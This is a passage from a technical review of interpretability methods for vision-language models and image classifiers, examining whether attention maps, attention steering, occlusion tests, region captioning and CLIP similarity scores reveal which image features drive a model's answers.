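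But a correlation between models could have many explanations, most obviously that better models are better at both. The six VIGOR models with 1 or 2 billion parameters had a mean average precision of 21.4, compared with 27.0 for the other 20, and small models tend to do worse on most tests. Models from the same family also share training data and design, so 16 models amount to fewer than 16 independent observations. Comparing models of the same size, or controlling for their scores on tests without images, would strengthen the evidence.

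A developer could use low overlap as a warning that a particular answer is wrong only if a given model hallucinates more often on images where its attention misses the object. This could be false even if the correlation across models were perfect. Testing it would require comparing correct and incorrect answers from the same model.

Finally, the correlation was calculated with attention maps. Since Grad-CAM ranks the models so differently, it might not have given the same result.

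Chen and colleagues also compared overlap with the quality of the captions that eight models wrote, and found a correlation of only 0.18. They take this as evidence that grounding and output quality are separate. But with eight models, the confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with almost any relationship. Chen and colleagues interpret the maps more carefully, stating that a model may attend to a region without using it.

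### Two features in the same place

Overlap scores cannot separate two features in the same place, as Serianni and colleagues concede of their own score, so a high score can wrongly suggest a hidden gender bias. In CelebA, the map for "eyeglasses" had an Attention-IoU of 0.86 with the map for "male", although the correlation between the two outputs was only 0.26. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were using the area around the eyes for two different purposes, so they trained separate models for "male" on portraits with and without glasses. When glasses covered the eyes, the map for "male" moved to the mouth, whereas it should have stayed where it was if the classifier had been using the glasses as a sign of gender. They conclude that the high score came from different features in the same place.

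The opposite error, a high overlap score for a faulty model, is more serious because it makes the model look sound. Bang and colleagues found ImageNet models with high overlap but low accuracy, and suggest that some may rely on a misleading feature of the object itself. For example, a classifier that recognises apples only by their red colour would have a map that covers the apple perfectly, but it would misclassify green apples. None of the tests with a planted bias would reveal this weakness in overlap scores, because the background in Waterbirds, the coloured square and the hair in the smile experiment all lie outside the reference region, where an overlap score might detect them.

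## Whether the attended region causes the answer

An overlap score supports a claim about a model's reasons only if the attended region affects the output. Suppose a classifier attends to a gull and answers "waterbird", but would give the same answer if a woodpecker replaced the gull. Its attention overlaps heavily with the bird, but the bird is not the reason for the answer. To test whether the attended region affects the answer, researchers have to change the attention weights or the image and check whether the answer changes.

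### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first argued about this in work on text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text word by word) with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews and detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention explains the output, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different outputs.

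To test the first premise, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with the change in output when they left a word out. With an LSTM encoder, the rank correlation between weights and gradients (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 for both. This is probably because an LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about the words around it, much as a transformer's vector for one image patch contains information from other patches. They did not treat gradients as the truth, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong.

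To test the second premise, that different attention weights should give a different output, "Attention is not Explanation" changed only those weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. It shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the altered attention highlighted "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 both times. Such alternatives existed for many texts. The main exception was summaries that the network classified as diabetic, where a few words determine the classification and changing the weights did change the output.

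Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first set of experiments and disputed the second. They argued that a network learns its attention parameters together with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace had overridden the attention weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce the altered weights. They also argued that an output can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not make the first false.

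They then showed that some of the tasks could not settle the question, because scrambling attention has little effect if the network barely needs it. When every word was given equal weight, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for classifying news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a second network to copy the first network's outputs while attending to different words. For film reviews, its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, although its attention differed by more than half the maximum possible amount. But these attention weights were less informative. When they were used to guide a simple network that processes each word in isolation, its F1 score was 0.700, compared with 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights.

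The original attention had therefore picked out words that matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the network's own output depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their second network is a reason to doubt that attention is the one faithful explanation. But it doesn't prove that the original attention was unfaithful, since two networks can reach the same outputs in different ways. The second premise carries over to image models, and researchers can test it by changing the attention in the model they want to explain.

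### Steering the answer with gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, ran such a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, using strips of six comic panels. They first looked for heads whose attention follows the question. For each strip, they asked what was happening in the first panel, then the second, and so on, and recorded the attention from the last token of the prompt to each panel. If Aₖⱼ is the attention that a head puts on panel j when the question is about panel k, then

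gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

Gandikota and Bau averaged this score over 500 strips. They used raw attention, without rescaling each head's attention on the image to sum to one, because they wanted heads that attend to the image strongly as well as selectively. A head that sends 1% of its attention to the image, all of it to the correct panel, would get a perfect score with rescaling but gets 0.01 without it. Most heads scored below about 0.05, and a few scored above 0.5. They call the top 100 of the 1,152 heads "gaze heads", most of which are in layers 20 to 28.

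To test whether these heads affect the answer, they asked the model for the main action in the strip without naming a panel. In these heads, they raised the relevance scores eᵢⱼ for one target panel and lowered them for the other five, so that all the image attention went to the target. They left attention to the text unchanged. Another language model then chose the panel that best matched the answer. It would choose the target 16.7% of the time by chance. The table shows the results for 500 new strips, with each panel as the target once.

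| Heads redirected | Answers that matched the target panel |
|---|---|
| Top 10 gaze heads | 45.3% |
| Top 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| Top 200 gaze heads | 73.0% |
| 100 random other heads from layers 20–35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Redirecting every head made the output incoherent, which suggests that the model needs the other heads to produce text. The main result held when Gandikota and Bau varied the procedure. A much weaker push on the relevance scores still gave 79.8%, and every other wording of the question gave at least 60%. They also changed the target every 50 tokens while the model was describing the strip. The order in which it described the panels had a correlation of 0.87 with the order of the targets, although it kept numbering them 1, 2, 3.

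The gaze heads are sufficient to steer the answer, but other heads can steer it too. Two earlier methods each chose 100 heads that attend to the image. Those heads moved the answer to the target 69.0% and 60.2% of the time, though only 43 and 26 of them were also gaze heads. The result for random heads depends on which heads they are drawn from. Those drawn from the half with the lowest gaze scores moved the answer to the target 38.6% of the time.

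The method also worked on photographs. Gandikota and Bau steered the gaze heads to the boxes around 23,452 objects and asked for the main object "in this part of the image". The model named the right category 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they steered random heads. Accuracy fell from 80.3% for large objects to 61.7% for small ones, and they had already excluded most of the small objects because their boxes covered too few tokens.

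They repeated the comic experiment on other models. For each model, the table gives the result for the number of heads that worked best on the test strips, so the figures slightly overstate performance.

| | Gaze heads | Random other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
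| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

(The random heads can fall below chance because incoherent answers, and answers nearly identical to the unsteered one, count as misses.)

InternVL3.5-8B is a less clear success than its best figure suggests, because with 50 heads, random ones did better than gaze heads (40.7% to 36.0%). Gandikota and Bau conclude that the two LLaVA models and Bunny have no comparable set of gaze heads. They note that the developers of these three models kept the image encoder frozen while training the rest, whereas the more successful families trained theirs on the vision-language task. Bunny and Ovis even started from the same type of encoder. But the models differ in many other ways, and Gandikota and Bau offer the frozen encoder only as a possible explanation.

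These experiments are good evidence that attention in certain heads determines which part of an image a model describes, but weaker evidence about why a model chooses one answer over another. A strip with six scenes has six reasonable answers, and steering selects one of them. Nobody has shown that steering the gaze heads toward the water would make a model call a woodpecker a waterbird.

### Scores averaged over all heads

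Many overlap scores, including the main ones in VIGOR, average attention over every head and layer. If only a small group of heads determines what the model describes, the average can hide most of a difference in where those heads attend. Suppose two models each have 1,152 heads, of which 100 are gaze heads. The gaze heads put 80% of their image attention on the bird in the first model and 20% in the second, while the other heads put 20% there in both. If we rescale each head's map before averaging, the models score 25% and 20%, so a gap of 60 percentage points in the heads that determine the answer shrinks to 5.

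Averaging the raw attention before rescaling gives more influence to heads that attend strongly to the image. If the gaze heads send half their attention to the image and the other heads send 5%, the two models score 49% and 20%. Papers should therefore report whether the maps were rescaled before or after averaging.

A separate score for the gaze heads would be more informative, as long as researchers choose the heads using different images from the ones they use for scoring. But Gandikota and Bau selected these heads because they follow the thing the question is about, so the heads may well attend to the bird even in a model whose answer depends on the water. A model like Bunny may also have no suitable heads to score.

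### Right region, wrong answer

A model can attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) asked four vision-language models about text in photographs and averaged the attention over heads to get a map for each question. To reduce patterns that appear whatever the question, they divided each map by the one produced when the model was asked for a general description of the same image. They then divided the attention inside the box around the answer by the average for boxes of the same size across the image. This ratio was above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

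The models seem to have struggled with small details. When the box covered less than 0.5% of the image, LLaVA-1.5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, and adding an enlarged crop of the box raised this to 70%. When the box covered at least 5% of the image, the crop raised accuracy only from 51% to 57%. GPT-4o also improved on the smallest boxes, from 66% to 76%.

A crop around the known answer also shows the model where to look, so these gains don't prove that the model had already found the right place. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence by using the model's own attention to choose the crops. These crops raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 48% to 55% on the same set of questions and from 42% to 62% on V*, the set about small objects in large photographs. For many of the questions the model got wrong, its attention must have contained usable information about the location.

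Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing but Not Believing* that the deeper layers of several model families attended more to the marked evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Models answered more accurately when the regions they already attended to were highlighted. The researchers suggest that associations learned from text sometimes override the image. This seems to have happened in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), which tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on altered pictures, such as animals with three legs. The model attended to the right details but often gave a wrong count, which the paper attributes to memorised knowledge.

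Models fail on small text and three-legged animals for different reasons. Enlarging the text changes the answer, so the region affects the output, but the model can't make out enough of it at the original size. If the model gives the usual number of legs whatever the picture shows, the region has no effect on the count. The overlap score would be high in both cases.

Measuring how concentrated the attention is doesn't help much either. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes a case in which the model PaliGemma denied that a dog was wearing a clearly visible collar. Its attention was on the dog and ranked in the top 15% of cases for concentration. When the paper converted the vectors at each layer into word probabilities, the probability of the correct answer, "Yes", rose up to layer 10 but dropped sharply at layer 14.

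Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*. Across 3,090 questions and three models, how spread out the attention was had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct (−0.01). But hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma, so the models did need information from those patches. Hiding a random 30% would show how much of the drop comes from losing that many patches of any kind. The overlap between attention and the relevant object could still predict correctness, because the correlation only measured spread, and attention can be sharply focused on the wrong object.

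A more direct approach is to measure what the attended image tokens contribute to the answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen et al., 2026) splits each head's output into a part from image tokens and a part from text tokens. For yes-or-no questions, it defines the effect of each part as the change in log p(Yes) − log p(No) when that part is switched off. In practice, it estimates these effects from gradients to save computation. In some heads, the image part pushes towards "no" and the text part pushes more strongly towards "yes". An attention map of such a head could show the right object even though the text determines the head's contribution.

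This separation is incomplete. By the later layers, the text tokens have already gathered information from the image, so switching off the text part also removes some visual evidence.

### Covering, blurring or replacing a region

Researchers can also leave the model alone and change the image. To test whether a classifier uses the bird, they can cover it with a grey patch, fill it with noise, blur it or paste something else in its place. The effect of the region is then the drop in the score for the original answer:

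effect = f(original image) − f(image without the region)

The common objection is that the altered image is unlike anything the model was trained on. A classifier that has never encountered a grey rectangle in the middle of a lake might change its answer because of the rectangle. The alteration can also leave some information about the bird in place. A hole cut along the bird's outline still shows its shape, and blurring removes fine detail but keeps most of the colour. A useful control is to make the same change to an area of the same size elsewhere in the image. Even then, an unchanged score does not prove that the model ignores the region. If the beak and the feet are each enough to identify the bird, covering either one alone will change nothing.

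Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, try to avoid having to choose a fill. They group an image's patches into clusters with similar CLIP vectors, so that one cluster might cover the bird and another the water. They then block attention to one cluster in every head of the image encoder, from the first layer on, so that other patches can't pick up its information. The cluster's importance is s − sₖ, where s is the original cosine between the image and the phrase and sₖ is the cosine with cluster k blocked.

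Blocking patches leaves the pixels unchanged but still puts the model in an unfamiliar state, because its training never blocked whole groups of patches. Blocking a patch of sky could also lower the cosine because CLIP was using that patch to store information about the whole image, as Jiang and colleagues found it does with outlier patches.

To compare their maps with others, Agarwal and colleagues replaced pixels with noise, starting with those each map ranked highest, and tracked CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. Averaged over the steps, accuracy was 0.18 with their maps, 0.34 with Grad-CAM and 0.38 with raw attention. Lower is better, because it means the pixels ranked highest mattered more to CLIP's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues themselves criticise noise as a fill, and such metrics have other reliability problems. Still, the poor result for raw attention is another reason not to assume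 that heavily attended patches determine the output.

Agarwal and colleagues also used their maps to sort CLIP's errors. They attributed only 9.1% of its errors on ImageNet to the background, and far more to confusion between similar categories. In one image, CLIP called a jaguar a cheetah even though the important region was the animal. In another, it correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, but the important region was the water.

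CLIP may often use the background even if the background causes few of its errors, because a familiar background can also help it get the right answer. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 categories in new settings, accuracy fell by an average of 24 percentage points. For some categories it hardly changed, and for others it fell by more than 50 points. Replacing the background produces more natural images than covering it with grey, but the editing model may also have altered the objects, which would account for part of the drop.

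The table combines where the model attends with the result of changing that region, assuming the change had a suitable control and no other region could supply the same evidence.

| Attention is on | Changing that region | Example | How to interpret the overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right region | Changes the answer | A model misreads a small sign but reads it correctly when enlarged | The high score is correct about the region, but the answer may be wrong or depend on the wrong feature there |
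| The right region | Does not change the answer | A model gives the usual number of legs for an animal with three | The high score is misleading |
| The wrong region | Changes the answer | A classifier identifies a waterbird by the water | The low score is a valid warning |
| The wrong region | Does not change the answer | An attention sink lies on a patch of empty sky | The low score may be a false alarm, and what the model uses is still unknown |

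## Captioning the attended region to infer what the model saw

Even when a region clearly affects a model's answer, a map of that region doesn't show which feature the model uses there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a network that estimates people's ages. The network placed three faces in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three maps highlighted the eyes. The researchers examined the network's internal channels and linked the youngest prediction to large irises, the middle one to the white of the eye and the eyebrows, and the oldest to wrinkles.

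Some researchers try to fill this gap by having a second model describe the highlighted region in words. *VALE* (2024) presents a system that explains an image classifier's decision with both a map and text. According to the survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), the system uses SHAP to estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the decision, then the segmentation model SAM, and finally a vision-language model to write the text.

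### From the map to a caption

The first step is to choose a threshold and keep the part of the map above it. In the earlier 16-patch example, a threshold just above half the maximum would leave the captioner with only the patch of sky containing the attention sink, while a threshold of a third of the maximum would add the whole bird. The same map could therefore produce the caption "clear blue sky" or "a white gull in flight", depending on the threshold.

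The next step is to crop the region or mask everything outside it. A segmentation model may change the region again. For example, if the map highlights only the beak but the segmentation model expands this to the whole bird, the caption will describe the whole bird.

A captioner then describes the result. The researcher checks the description against the intended concept by looking for a matching word, comparing text vectors, or asking a language model whether the two match.

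### How accurate region captioners are

*Describe Anything* (Lian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that captions regions a user marks with a mask. The model receives the full image and an enlarged crop around the region, each with its mask. It uses attention to add information from the full image to the crop's features, and a language model writes a detailed description from the result.

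To test it, they wrote DLC-Bench, a set of 892 questions about 100 regions. On questions about details that are present, a caption gains a point for getting the detail right, loses a point for getting it wrong, and receives nothing for leaving it out. On other questions, it gains a point for not mentioning something absent, such as a corgi's hidden head. A language model that reads only the caption decides which answer applies.

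The table gives scores as percentages of the maximum. It includes two later captioners, one from *Grasp Any Region* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and one called CycleGRPO, from *Actor as Its Own Critic* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| | Details present | Details absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 79.6 | 61.5 |
| Describe Anything, 3B | 52.3 | 82.2 | 67.3 |
| Grasp Any Region, 1B | 48.9 | 87.0 | 67.9 |
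| CycleGRPO, 4B | 51.2 | 84.2 | 67.7 |

*Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026) reports that an extended version of CycleGRPO reached 67.8 in October 2026, so the best scores have hardly moved in 18 months. The differences between the three specialised captioners are also too small to mean much, since Wang and colleagues got only 64.5 when they reran Describe Anything.

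The judge may be lowering the scores. Wang and colleagues found that it rejected "a black taxi" as a van but accepted a description of a wooden cabinet as a microwave. When they used GPT-4o as the judge and showed it the region, the average score for Grasp Any Region rose from 67.9 to 77.1. Nearly all of the gain came from details that were present.

A captioner used to check what a classifier relies on has to describe properties such as colour and shape correctly. Wang and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about marked regions.

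| % correct | Colour | Shape | Texture | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe Anything, 3B | 55 | 39 | 41 | 36 |
| Grasp Any Region, 8B | 59 | 55 | 76 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 69 | 59 | 67 |

These questions are harder than average because the regions cover only 4.4% of the image on average, and because Wang and colleagues removed every question that four general models all answered correctly. Newer general models would probably do better. Still, a captioner that often gets the shape of a small region wrong is a poor way to find out whether a classifier uses shape.

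People don't always agree on whether a region caption is accurate. In *MIRCaps* (2026), a dataset of captions for images and regions, three people rated samples on eight questions. On the hallucination check, whole-image captions averaged 0.97 and region captions 0.74. The three raters' averages for the region captions were 0.55, 0.74 and 0.94.

### Matching the caption to the concept

Word matching is easy to check but crude. A search for "gull" misses "seabird" and accepts "no gull is visible". Comparing text vectors handles synonyms better, but unrelated answers can get a fairly high score. In a test reported by Lian and colleagues, where captioners had to name marked objects, the answers of one older model, GPT4RoI, averaged 51.3 out of 100 for vector similarity but only 12.0 for overlap in wording. A similarity of 50 may mean that the caption is mostly wrong, so researchers need to know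 what unrelated captions score before choosing a cutoff.

A language model used as a judge can take account of negation and context, but its strictness affects the score. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, on the relationships between marked objects, the 8B version of Grasp Any Region scored 62.2 with GPT-4o as the judge and 46.7 with OpenAI's o3. The ranking of the ten captioners hardly changed. A judge may therefore be good enough for comparing two models, but the percentage of captions that "match the concept" depends heavily on the choice of judge.

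### Why two models can get the same caption

Even a perfect captioner and a perfect judge would not solve the problem mentioned at the start, that the captioner receives nothing from the tested model except the region. Call the image I, the region R, the tested model M and the caption C. Then

P(C | I, R, M) = P(C | I, R)

For a given image and region, any caption is equally likely whichever model attended to that region. If one model uses colour there and another uses shape, a caption that mentions colour is as likely for one as for the other, so it isn't evidence of which model uses colour.

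In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a case from rendered scenes that contain a red or blue ball or cube. They attached two classifiers to the same frozen network, one for shape and one for colour. For a picture of a red ball, the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps both highlighted the ball and were nearly identical. A region captioner would probably describe the highlighted region as "a red ball" both times. The colour classifier would then pass a test for the concept "ball", and the shape classifier a test for "red".

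More detailed captions make this worse, because a captioner that mentions the colour, shape, texture and material of everything it receives will match almost any concept visible in the region. DLC-Bench gives higher scores to captions with this kind of detail.

CycleGRPO trains its captioner differently, but this doesn't solve the problem. The model writes six captions for a region and then tries six times to find the region again from each caption. A caption's reward is the average IoU between the original region and the six regions found from it. This reward discourages vague captions, although *PixVL* (2026) points out that an overly broad description can still achieve moderate overlap. It also favours details that distinguish an object from its neighbours in the picture. If a red ball lies next to a blue one, the word "red" helps the model find the red ball again, even if the tested classifier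 uses only shape.

### Whether captions narrow the possibilities

The advantage of captioning the attended region is that software can sort thousands of captions, for example to find that a bird classifier's maps often fall on boats. For a single image, a person can narrow the list of features by looking at the map. If the map highlights a red ball and is faithful, the classifier may be using redness or roundness, but it is probably not using the yellow cylinder at the other end of the scene. A person can see this without the caption "a red ball".

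Comparing many images can also distinguish concepts that one image can't, when each scene contains several objects. A model that detects red might attend to red balls and red cubes, while one that detects balls might attend to red and blue balls, so the captions of those regions would differ. This would not help in Zhao and colleagues' scenes, because both classifiers' maps should fall on the same ball or cube every time.

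The list may also omit the feature that matters. Captions cover what people usually write about, but a classifier may use a faint texture or a camera artefact that nobody describes. A caption of a patch's pixels will miss any information in the patch's vector that came from elsewhere in the image.

Captions are more useful as a source of hypotheses to test. *RaVL* (2024) takes this approach with vision-language models, though it groups similar image regions instead of captioning them. It first collects features that recur across a dataset, such as flowers or butterflies. It then gets its evidence about the tested model by checking which of these features contribute to classification errors when they are present.

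### Lost context, leaked context and guesses

A tight crop can remove what the captioner needs to recognise an object. In Lian and colleagues' tests, a captioner scored 60.1 on DLC-Bench with only a tight crop, 65.4 when the crop included some of the surroundings, and 67.3 when the full image was added. Even with the full image, Describe Anything called a frog-shaped slipper "a bright green frog". Wang and colleagues attribute this error to the model's limited use of the wider scene, which showed a bedroom.

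But the context that makes captions more accurate also makes them less useful for testing an attention map. If a classifier attends to the water beside a gull, a captioner that receives the surroundings may write "water beneath a swimming gull", and a check for the word "gull" will count this as attention to the bird. When Lian and colleagues triple the width and height of a region's box, the original box can be as little as a ninth of the crop. *One Patch to Caption Them All* (2025), which produces captions from the vectors of chosen patches, also reports that captions for sets of regions tend to resemble captions of the whole image.

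Blanking out everything except the attended region still leaves its outline, so a captioning model could describe a gull-shaped patch of plain white on a grey background as "a white bird". In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) warn that filling the masked area with a colour creates artificial edges that affect a network's features. Lian and colleagues found that ordinary vision-language models often handle cropped or masked images poorly and may refuse to describe them.

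Drawing a mark on the full image avoids blanking, but the type of mark matters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 38.4 on DLC-Bench with the region outlined, 28.5 with a cross at its centre, and 25.4 with a box around it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the box worked best. GPT-4o scored 41.0 with the mask as a separate input, but Lian and colleagues reported 61.5 for the same model, so other details of the set-up must matter too.

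Captioners also describe details that are usually present, even when the image doesn't show them. Some of DLC-Bench's questions about absent details test this by asking about features that are typical of an object but missing from the one in the picture. Describe Anything's score of 82.2 on the questions about absent details implies that it failed 9% to 18% of them, depending on how many failures lost it a point. Such guesses are especially risky when the aim is to detect spurious cues. A captioner has probably learned from its training images that gulls appear near water, so, like the classifier, it may call an unclear white shape on a lake a gull because of the water.

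### Decoding the tested model's own features

Some methods caption the tested model's internal features instead of the pixels. *DeVil* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) trains a small network to translate the feature vector at one position in one layer into a prompt for a frozen language model. The network learns from three million captioned images, using features averaged over each layer's positions, and training randomly drops positions and layers so that the network also works on single vectors. For one position in a ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer gave "pizza on a wooden table" and an earlier layer gave "a plate of food at the table", a difference that must come from the features because the pixels were the same.

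This lets two networks with the same map get different descriptions, but the descriptions still don't show what the output depends on. Zhao and colleagues' shape and colour classifiers share a network, so DeViL would give both the same text. The translator also learned from captions people wrote for whole images, and may add details that are likely but absent from the features. Dani and colleagues evaluate DeViL partly by how well its text matches such captions, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

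*TExplain* (2023) uses a similar translator and finds the most frequent words across a class, which can reveal spurious features. But frequent words may simply describe what the images contain. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives an example in which an earlier method, which uses features of the whole image, explained the prediction "person" by the shape of a car. The paper's method isolates the features that drive the prediction and translates only those.

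*TextCAM* connects the words to the output through the weights of a class activation map such as Grad-CAM. For each channel j, Zhao and colleagues find the images that activate it most and least, and compute the direction pⱼ in CLIP's vector space that best separates the two groups. They then add up these directions for a class c:

T = Σⱼ wⱼaⱼpⱼ

Here aⱼ is the channel's average activation in the image and wⱼ is its weight for class c. The final step is to find words whose CLIP vectors are close to T. For the red ball, this gave "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier, although their maps were almost the same. The two classifiers share every channel, so the difference in words comes from the weights.

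This convincingly shows that the same region can yield different words for different models, but the test was easy because the vocabulary contained only three colours and three shapes. A classifier that used the highlight on the ball would still have received one of those six words. The directions pⱼ also depend on which images activate a channel. If those images all show gulls on water, CLIP can't tell whether the channel responds to the gull or the water.

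Concept relevance propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues used on the faces, extends layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes the output's value back through one chosen channel at a time, which gives a map for that channel and an estimate of its contribution. To find out what the channel represents, the researchers collect the images in which it contributed most to a prediction. For a woodpecker called the Northern Flicker, an ordinary map highlighted the head, including its black eye and red stripe, but the channel analysis suggested that a dotted texture on the body contributed most to the prediction. The method uses no captioner, but the names "dots" and "red spot" are the researchers' own interpretations of the example images, as they acknowledge.

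In CE-FAM, Kuroki and Yamasaki train a branch on the classifier's activation maps to reproduce CLIP's vector for the image, so they can score any phrase against the branch's output without naming channels by hand. To measure how much a concept contributes, they find the channels that matter most for its score, replace the values in one channel at a time with an average, and record how far the classifier's confidence drops. This directly tests whether the classifier relies on those channels, but they may also carry other concepts, and the branch may have learned to predict "beak" from feathers because CLIP's vectors for the training images reflect both.

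All of these methods need access to the model's internals, and all but the last also need a way to interpret channels or features. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities, which it uses to repeatedly revise a text prompt for generating images. It then collects the words that produce high confidence. For one classifier's "daisy" class, these words pointed to the vegetation in the background instead of the flower. The words describe the class in general, so they may not explain the classifier's answer for a particular photograph.

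### Controls for region captions

A researcher who can only caption regions can still measure how much the attention map contributes to the result. The simplest control is to caption random regions of the same size and shape in the same image. Suppose 80% of captions for attended regions mention a bird, compared with 60% for random regions. The map then accounts for only 20 percentage points, and the other 60 come from birds that fill much of the image or from a captioner that uses the surroundings. This control requires many more captions. *PerceptionDLM* (2026) speeds up captioning by describing several regions at once, but it scored only 51.9 on DLC-Bench.

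Random regions don't control for a model's tendency to attend to the middle of every picture. To control for this, the researcher can caption the area of this image that the model attended to in another image. If those captions mention the bird almost as often as captions of the region attended to in this image, the map is weak evidence of how the model responds to this image. A third check is to replace the region's pixels with plain grey but keep everything else. If the caption still mentions a gull, the captioner is inferring it from the outline or the context.

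None of these controls shows which feature in the region the model uses. To find out, the researcher has to change a feature the caption mentions and rerun the tested model. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) used a related test for explanations based on a classifier's neurons. People read each explanation and, from a list of labelled neurons, picked up to five that seemed to match it. Switching these off one by one steadily lowered the probability of the predicted class. People also covered the parts of the image that an explanation named, but covering a region removes its colour and shape together.

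It is better to edit one feature and leave the rest alone. This is easy in a rendered scene but harder in a photograph, where an editing program may alter other details. The researcher should caption the region again to check that the edit is visible, but the evidence comes from the tested model's output. If the red ball becomes blue, the caption should change from "a red ball" to "a blue ball" for both of Zhao and colleagues' classifiers, but only the colour classifier should change its answer.

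## Image-text similarity as a test for a concept

Instead of captioning a region, researchers can choose a phrase themselves, such as "a gull", and measure how well it matches the image or crop. The usual measure is the cosine between CLIP's vector v for the image and its vector c for the text, or a rescaled version called CLIPScore. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) gives the formula as

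CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIP learned by matching images to captions within a batch, so the cosine is good for choosing the best match from a list. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed the rescaled version for rating image captions without human-written references. It matched human ratings better than older metrics that need references, though it was weaker on news captions, which depend on knowledge from outside the image. Neither number was designed to test for a concept, which requires a yes or no about one detail in the picture rather than a ranking of whole captions.

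### Why there is no natural threshold

CLIPScore can in theory reach 2.5. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives its range as 0 to 1, which is roughly true in practice because CLIP's cosines rarely exceed 0.4. Even wrong captions can score well within this range. In *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, Nam, Im and colleagues (2024) show a photograph whose caption mentions a snowboard that isn't there but has a CLIPScore of 0.613, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.245.

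CLIP's training explains why the raw values mean so little. For one image and a batch of texts with cosines s₁, s₂ and so on, the training loss depends on the probabilities

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

where τ is a learned constant called the temperature. If every cosine rose by 0.1, the probabilities would not change, so nothing in the loss determines what cosine a matching pair should have. The temperature also makes small differences count. CLIP's is about 0.01, so a text with a lead of 0.05 is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as its rival. CLIP can therefore sort captions well even if all the cosines lie close together.

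A researcher can still set a threshold using labelled examples. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, do this to find wrong words in captions. They hide random words and image patches, and give each word an error score based on how much the CLIPScore rises when the word is hidden. They then use labelled captions to choose a cutoff that keeps a given type of error, such as the share of flagged words that are correct, below a limit with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds only for data similar to the labelled captions. Someone testing for "beak" could set a cutoff in the same way from images with and without a visible beak, but the cutoff would be little use if the two groups had nearly the same scores.

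### Images with and without the part

Kazmierczak and colleagues found in October 2025 that this can happen. They studied concept bottleneck models, which score an image for a list of named concepts and then predict its class from those scores. Of the 29 such systems they list, 28 use CLIP.

For each test, they chose a class, a part that class usually has, and a second class that never has it. One test used "tail" with tiger cats and gondolas, and another used "black wingtips" with herring gulls and worm-eating warblers. They then compared CLIP's scores for the part in three groups of images: the first class with the part, the first class without it, and the second class. They ran 10 such tests on ImageNet, 10 on the bird dataset CUB, and 9 on MonumAI, a set of 908 photographs of monuments, and repeated the random sampling of images 10 times. The scores in the table appear to be cosines multiplied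 by 100. The failure rate is the share of cases where the group without the part scored higher than the group with it.

| | Usual class, part present | Usual class, part absent | Other class, part absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

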